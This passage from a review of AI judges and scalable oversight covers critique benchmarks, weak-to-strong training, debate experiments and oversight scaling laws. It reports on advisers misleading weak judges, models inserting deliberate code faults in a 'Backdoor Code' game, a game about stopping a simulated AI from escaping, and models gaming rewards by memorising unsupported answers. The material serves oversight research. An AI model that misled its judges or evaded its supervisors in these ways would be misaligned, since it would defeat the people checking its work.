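CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Critiques that contractors had edited were about as thorough as the model's own and had fewer invented problems. The contractors helped mostly by removing false comments, and less often added missing ones.

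### Naming the first wrong step

Benchmarks with annotated solutions can test a critique without asking people to rate it. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,999 solutions to variants of school mathematics problems. The judge had to decide whether each solution was correct, name the first wrong step and explain the mistake. The table gives percentages, and those in the last two columns are out of all wrong solutions.

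| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | First error located | Error also explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6 | 83.0 | 38.9 | 32.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1 | 89.8 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.3 | 93.8 | 30.6 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 98.3 | 29.1 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 77.3 | 52.3 | 9.8 | 5.1 |

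GPT-4 Turbo found the actual error in only about half of the wrong solutions it rejected. When it did, it nearly always explained the error correctly. Llama 3 8B explained only half of the errors it located, which suggests that some of its locations were guesses. Its rejection rate was the best in the table only because it rejected almost everything.

Models ranked differently as critics than as solvers in two ways. First, Claude 3 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2, both general models, came close to GPT-4 at solving the original problems but fell more than 20 points behind it on a combined critique score. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since strong models solved most of the problems. Second, several models specially trained on mathematics scored near zero as critics. WizardMath accepted 99.3% of correct solutions but rejected only 0.5% of wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues found that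 such models tended to answer the question instead of marking the solution, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a lack of mathematical ability.

ProcessBench repeats the test on harder problems, using 3,400 solutions by 12 models. At least three experts had to agree on the first wrong step in a solution, and about 30% of solutions were excluded because the experts could not agree. The table gives results in per cent for Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

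| Judge | First error located | Sound solutions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 74.8 | 91.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 19.0 | 96.3 |

Reasoning models are the best critics, and larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family, as we would expect if the ability to critique solutions depended on the ability to solve problems. The clearest exception is Qwen2.5-Math 72B. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it solved more competition problems than the general Qwen2.5 72B (86.9% against 82.5% on MATH, and 47.6% against 44.2% on OlympiadBench). But as a critic, it averaged 45.5 on ProcessBench's overall score, compared with 61.2 for the general model. It missed most of the real errors, though it rarely reported false ones.

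ProcessBench also shows that on hard problems, a correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those for school problems and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH contained a faulty step. A judge that only compares final answers would accept all of these flawed solutions, as the reasoning models did with many of Sun and colleagues' flawed arguments.

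*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on solutions written by stronger models. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking each step of 200 olympiad solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Of 29 judges, GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions but only 70.6% when it had to identify the first wrong step. A judge that never reports an error would score 50% on both tasks.

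Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost the same on identifying the first wrong step, at 52.5% and 53.5%, but Gemini reported many errors that didn't exist and Claude missed most of the real ones. The published averages imply that Gemini located the error in about 52% of flawed solutions and accepted about 52% of correct ones, compared with about 26% and 81% for Claude.

The weakest judges accepted nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues observe that the judges' ranking roughly matches their ability to solve hard mathematics, and suggest that a judge needs some ability to solve problems in order to check solutions.

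They also argue that checking is easier than solving, because the three models that wrote the steps judged a larger share of them correctly than they had written correctly. That is a low standard, because a model could make the two shares equal just by accepting all its own steps.

### Critiques that lead to a better answer

RealCritic scores a critique by whether it leads to a correct answer. The judge reads a solution, writes a critique and then gives a corrected answer, and its score is the percentage of these answers that are correct. Half of the 2,093 solutions were already correct, so a judge that changed nothing would score about 50%. The table gives each model's average percentage score over eight sets of mathematics and science questions.

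| Model | Solving alone | After criticising its own answer | After criticising another model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The rank correlation between solving alone and correcting other models' answers is only 0.49. But o1-mini's solving score is suspiciously low. It scored 20.1% on college mathematics, then 44.1% after reviewing its own answers, which looks more like a problem with reading its first answers than a gain from critique. If o1-mini ranked first among the solvers, the correlation would be 0.77. Six models are too few to establish whether better solvers are also better at correcting other models' answers.

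Qwen2.5-Math solved 86.3% of the 292 science questions from MMLU by itself. When it first had to criticise another model's solution to the same questions, only 38.0% of its final answers were right, fewer than in the original solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models got fewer than half of their final answers right after critique.

Much of this damage came from models reporting flaws that didn't exist. When reviewing their own work, most models corrected fewer than 5% of their wrong answers, but often changed more than 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Tang and colleagues tried to stop models from solving the problem again instead of critiquing the answer, but the score still depends on the ability to solve the problem, because a judge that finds the flaw must also produce the right answer.

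### Training critics

Research on judges trained only to give verdicts, such as J1, left open whether learning to judge makes a model better at solving problems. Experiments with critics partly answer this question. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning on the same data to solve problems, criticise solutions, or do both. Training on critique alone clearly improved solving, but far less than training on solving did. The models trained to do both performed best at each task.

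*Critique-Coder* (2025) found much the same for programming. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench after mixed training, 2.4 points more than after training on solving alone. Its average advantage on four tests of logical reasoning was 4.0 points. Training on critique alone did worse than training on solving alone.

So critique training does transfer modestly to solving, but this doesn't show whether the two are one ability. A critic that works through a problem to check a solution also practises solving it, so some transfer could occur even if the abilities are separate. The transfer could also be modest because a critic gets no practice in producing complete answers, rather than because the abilities differ.

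Training can greatly improve a model's critique even when its knowledge of mathematics stays about the same. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on solutions in which people had labelled each step, and its average score on ProcessBench rose from 19.9 to 56.5. The trained version labels each step instead of writing a critique, so some of the improvement may come from no longer having to follow a prompt.

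A trained critic can also improve the answers of an unchanged model. In *Critique-RL* (2025), such a model revised its answers with a trained critic's help and scored 8.62 points higher than a model trained directly on the problems. The extra computation does not explain the advantage, because one round of critique and revision also beat a majority vote over 12 answers from the directly trained model.

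### Missed and invented flaws in proofs

Current models both accept flawed proofs and reject sound ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5 35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a narrow range given the difference in size. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the larger ones, but the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

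The researchers read the verdicts in which judges had accepted flawed proofs and found two recurring mistakes. In one, the judge repeated the faulty step and agreed with it, which points to weak reasoning. In the other, the judge noticed that an argument was missing, supplied one, and passed the proof. That judge can do the mathematics but does not require the written proof to be complete. One of the team's prompts uses this habit by asking the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

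A set of 12 such prompts allowed GPT-OSS-120B to find the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs at least once, whereas the strictest single prompt found 108. The model had 12 attempts at each proof, and the team had tuned the prompts on the same proofs, so this result does not show what the model would report on a normal reading. The prompts also made it reject up to 37.3% of sound proofs. A later version, which accepts a proof if it passes at least 8 of 12 readings, provides stronger evidence. It raised the balanced accuracy of a different model, Qwen3.5 35B, from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs. Naik and colleagues conclude that smaller models have most of the mathematical ability they need but do not reliably use it.

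Strictness alone replaces missed flaws with wrongly rejected proofs. When a prompt required step-by-step grading, most models missed almost no flaws, but they rejected so many sound proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suspect that a judge looking at single steps overlooks how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

In research mathematics, a judge can miss real errors or reject valid proofs because it lacks knowledge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs that experts had examined. An ordinary judge caught the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, but missed false statements about unfamiliar mathematics in an otherwise rigorous text. A stricter step-by-step system wrongly failed 3 of the 11 valid proofs because it did not know properties that specialists take for granted.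 More careful reasoning would probably not have prevented these mistakes, though the sample is tiny.

When a critique flags several steps, flagging correct steps lowers its precision and missing wrong ones lowers its recall. If a proof has three wrong steps and a judge flags four steps, two of them rightly, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports both figures and combines eight runs of the judge pessimistically, which favours recall.

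### Reviewing code at scale

Code review shows why a critic's users may prefer precision. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 code changes contain a serious bug, and a critic catches 80% of these but flags 10% of the clean changes. It would give 40 true warnings and 95 false ones, so programmers would soon learn to ignore it.

OpenAI favoured precision over recall in the code reviewer that Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in the post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the company did this to keep programmers' trust, and its own programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. In a talk of the same title as the post, Trębacz (2025) reports that the reviewer worked much better with access to the whole codebase than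 with only the changed lines. As with the judges that received source documents, some of what looks like poor judgment was due to missing information.

Trębacz also reports that the reviewer reads every code change inside OpenAI and that over 80% of programmers' reactions are positive. The reactions are evidence about how often the reviewer invents flaws, since programmers can dismiss false warnings, but not about how often it misses bugs, since nobody reacts to a bug it did not mention. Missed bugs are a particular concern because the same Codex model writes and reviews code, and Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers when the answers are their own.

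## Experiments in which weaker models supervise stronger ones

A judge can be weaker than the model it evaluates, as when an older model grades a newer one or when people check one that outperforms them. Research on making such supervision reliable is called scalable oversight, and much of it uses a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

These experiments follow two designs. In weak-label training, a weak model labels a set of examples and a stronger model trains on the labels. The weak model never sees the strong model's work, so the outcome depends largely on how the strong model learns from imperfect labels. In weak judging, the only one of the two designs that measures judging, the weaker model reads and evaluates what the stronger one has written.

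### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard form of weak-label training at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained one copy of a larger model, the student, on these weak labels, and another copy on correct labels to find the best the larger model could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

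PGR = (student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best accuracy − weak model's accuracy).

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong student trained on its labels scores 72%, and a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the weak model and the copy, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the errors in the weak model's labels did no harm. The ratio is unstable when the weak model and the copy have similar scores. If they score 78% and 80%, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

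The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (sentiment, ethics, common sense and others) | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
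| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when the gap was small |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Burns and colleagues explain the successes by proposing that the student already learned how to do the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to bring that ability out.

Reward modelling gave the worst results. It is also the task closest to LLM-as-a-judge, because the student learns to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the data was complete, as the student began to copy the weak model's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by only about 0.05.

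Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, worked best on the language datasets. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Training a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the previous model, helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

The setup probably makes the problem look easier than it will be for models that surpass people, because pretraining data contains many human answers to tasks like these. Burns and colleagues warn that knowledge no person has written down may be harder to elicit.

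### Later work on weak labels

Later research has explained the gap better but has not generally closed it. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still tend to trail those trained on correct ones, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the student's accuracy and calibration. It finds that the weak model needs to be both accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not train for too long.

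*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) extends the question to reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that the model generates for itself. Success depended mostly on what the model knew from pretraining and whether its written reasoning supported its answers before this training. Some models quickly earned nearly the maximum reward by memorising answers that their reasoning did not support. Fine-tuning them on worked reasoning beforehand restored their ability to handle new problems. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theory of the reward-modelling case, which assumes that the strong model has relevant knowledge from pretraining.

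If success depends this much on the student, a high PGR is poor evidence that the supervisor could judge the student's work.

### Similar and dissimilar supervisors

A supervisor may also contribute knowledge that the student lacks. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed CAPA, a measure of how similar two models are (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does.

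Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over multiple-choice questions. Suppose the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has k options. Independent models would then agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

If a is 0.8, b is 0.7 and there are four options, the expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.02, or 0.58. If the models actually agree 70% of the time, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Unlike some older measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

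Goel and colleagues then repeated the weak-label experiment on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy between the two models, and it weakened to −0.35 when the accuracy gap was held fixed.

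On average, the students scored 75.1% before training, 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% after training on correct ones. The supervisors scored 79.2%, higher than the students did before training, because they had already trained on the task. They were weaker only in size and potential. These averages imply a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.46, close to what Burns and colleagues found for large students on similar tasks.

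The most informative cases are questions on which the supervisor disagreed with the student trained on correct labels. On these questions, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time when the supervisor was wrong and 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right. If every question had two options, as in the original experiment, this student gave the same answer as its supervisor 42% of the time when the supervisor was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

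Goel and colleagues attribute the 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of it may be due to chance, since two training runs of the same model would not get exactly the same questions right. But chance alone would not explain why the student followed correct labels more often than incorrect ones.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge's similarity to the model it is judging also affects its verdicts. In a separate experiment, nine judges without reference answers marked free-form answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%. The judge was therefore lenient to both models, but so much more lenient to the smaller Qwen model that it ranked that model above Llama.

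The judges marked answers from 39 models, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. More accurate models tend to be more similar to a capable judge, so part of this correlation reflects better answers. With accuracy held fixed, the correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for several smaller judges.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but an unbiased judge that re-solves each problem would show the same pattern, because similar models make the same mistakes more often. Either way, the user needs a judge whose errors differ from those of the model being judged. Such judges may become harder to find, because among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found this.

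### Judges that lack the text

To test weak judges, researchers must put the judge at a disadvantage to the model it judges, and the simplest way is to withhold information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked hard two-choice comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The judge could not see the story, but the models advising it could.

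In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for one answer. The researchers ran each consultancy twice, with the adviser arguing for the right answer once and the wrong answer once. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds. Advisers in both formats could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
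|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

With models as judges, debate closed 62% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it, while consultancy closed 13%. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy, where no one could rebut a misleading adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which human judges often made mistakes in consultancy because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

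These judges knew less than the debaters, but Khan and colleagues describe them as otherwise about as capable, so the result cannot show whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

### Judges that lack the ability

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two disadvantages. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in every debate, and four models served as judges. On three tasks, the judge lacked an article that the debaters could read. On five others, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any disadvantage lay in its knowledge or reasoning. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered the question on its own.

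| Judge | Article withheld | Same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No improvement | Worse after debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better after debate | Better after debate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better after debate | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better after debate | Worse after debate |

Debate reliably helped only when the judge could not read the article and was capable enough to use the debaters' arguments. Every judge did even better when it could read the article. When judges and debaters had the same information, the two judges of intermediate capability gained little or nothing from debate. They are the best test of weak supervision in that setting, because the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was no weaker than the debaters, and the weakest, Gemma 7B, was probably too weak to benefit.

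This contrast suggests that advisers can make up for a judge's missing knowledge more easily than for its weak reasoning. A quotation gives the judge the missing fact, much as a reference answer does, but an argument is useful only to a judge that can tell whether it is sound. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests, verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations and arguments together.

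The judge's errors support this reading. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged and attributed 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it. The causes of 12 errors on questions about common misconceptions were more varied, and half of those questions were ambiguous. Both samples are small and come from the strongest judge.

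Judging accuracy roughly followed general capability. Gemma 7B was the worst judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equally accurate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning distracts it from better arguments in the transcript. These models were not trained to reason at length, as later models were, so the result may not apply to current judges.

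### When the stronger model chooses its side

The adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, where an adviser normally argues for the answer it would choose itself. Kenton and colleagues therefore also analysed the cases where the assigned answer matched the adviser's own choice. That choice was right on 88% of questions with an article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions that included images.

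In consultancy, judges accepted the adviser's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Training a model on such verdicts would reward its mistakes along with its successes. When a second model argued the other side, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

### Debate with current models

Replications with newer models have not settled whether debate helps a weaker judge that has the same information as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Debate improved people's judgments. Among the models, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The rise was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and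 the fall was not significant (p = 0.068). In most settings, models showed no improvement comparable to people's.

The two judges started out almost equally accurate on the questions, so initial accuracy cannot explain why one improved and the other got worse. If the difference is not noise, it reflects something else, such as how well each model weighs two competing arguments.

The way the stronger models interact also affects the judge's accuracy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B as judges of pairs of stronger models, including GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4. In 10 of 12 conditions, the judges were more accurate when the stronger models tried to resolve their disagreement together than when they debated. This could be because models that cooperate often reach the right answer, which leaves the judge less to decide. Cooperation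 is risky if the models share a mistake or want to mislead the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a weak judge in a setting closer to how developers would use one. The judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and decides whether the answer deserves a reward. In the debate condition, it also sees a critic's position or argument. The study reports that debate helps the judge, which fits the earlier finding that critiques help people notice flaws they would have missed.

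### How success changes as both sides improve

A snapshot of one judge and one author does not show what will happen when both get stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled supervision as a game between a supervisor and an adversary, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the supervisor's rating is S and the adversary's is A, the supervisor wins with probability

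1 / (1 + 10^((A − S)/400)).

They then plotted these ratings against the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they used as a measure of general capability. The fitted curve can have a flat part where models are too weak to play, a sloping part where more capable models play better, and another flat part where models cannot play any better. The slopes show which side benefits more from a general improvement in AI.

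| Game | Supervisor's task | Supervisor's slope | Adversary's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | Steeper | Positive |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | Positive | Nearly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | Nearly flat | Steep |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Positive | Nearly flat |

Suppose a game is evenly matched, with a supervisor slope of 0.5 and an adversary slope of 0. If both models gain 400 points of general capability, the supervisor's rating rises by 200 points and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 76%. If the slopes are reversed, its chance of winning falls to 24%.

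The debate result suggests that a judge's accuracy depends more on its own capability than on the debaters'. The slopes in the table come from 20 questions on common misconceptions. Sets of 20 questions on reading comprehension and logic gave similar results, although the logic results were noisier. On a fourth set, both slopes were mostly flat. As in other comparisons across models, the stronger judges were better at everything, so the debate result doesn't show which capability made them more accurate.

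The slope in Backdoor Code is steep because stronger models were more likely to produce a working fault. Those faults were no harder to detect than the working faults of weaker models. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors made by stronger models are harder to catch, perhaps because a fault that a model inserts on purpose differs from a mistake it fails to notice.

Engels and colleagues also calculated whether a chain of supervisors would help, with each model checking one slightly stronger than itself. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the supervisor would have a 400-point advantage over an adversary of equal general capability. If the adversary is 400 points stronger, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of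 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%.

Engels and colleagues estimated that, across their four games, even the best chain would succeed less than 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger than the first supervisor. Debate had the highest rate, but a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time. The estimates extend trends from simple games played by models from early 2025 or before, so they are better evidence about which games favour the supervisor than about the actual risk.

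### How far judging can exceed solving

The debate experiments allow a direct comparison of judging with solving, because the same model answers each question alone and then again after reading the arguments. When the debaters could quote a text that the judge lacked, the arguments raised the judge's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the gain was small or absent for the 2024 judges and under 6 points for GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse. In these tests, judging exceeded solving by a wide margin only when the debaters supplied evidence that the judge could check.

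The limit depends on the experimental conditions. Most of the questions had answers with no short proof that a judge could check, and the judges could not run code or look things up. The judges also had little or no training in judging debates, and Kenton and colleagues expect such training to help.

A weak judge should also be compared with simply accepting every answer. On the text questions without an article, accepting every answer Gemini 1.5 Pro chose would have been right 84% of the time. A judge that accepted 90% of the correct answers and rejected 40% of the wrong ones would be right 82% of the time, which is slightly worse. Dorner and colleagues' limit on saving human labels would therefore apply to it. It would still be useful as a filter, because 89% of the answers it accepted would be correct, a gain of almost 5 points.
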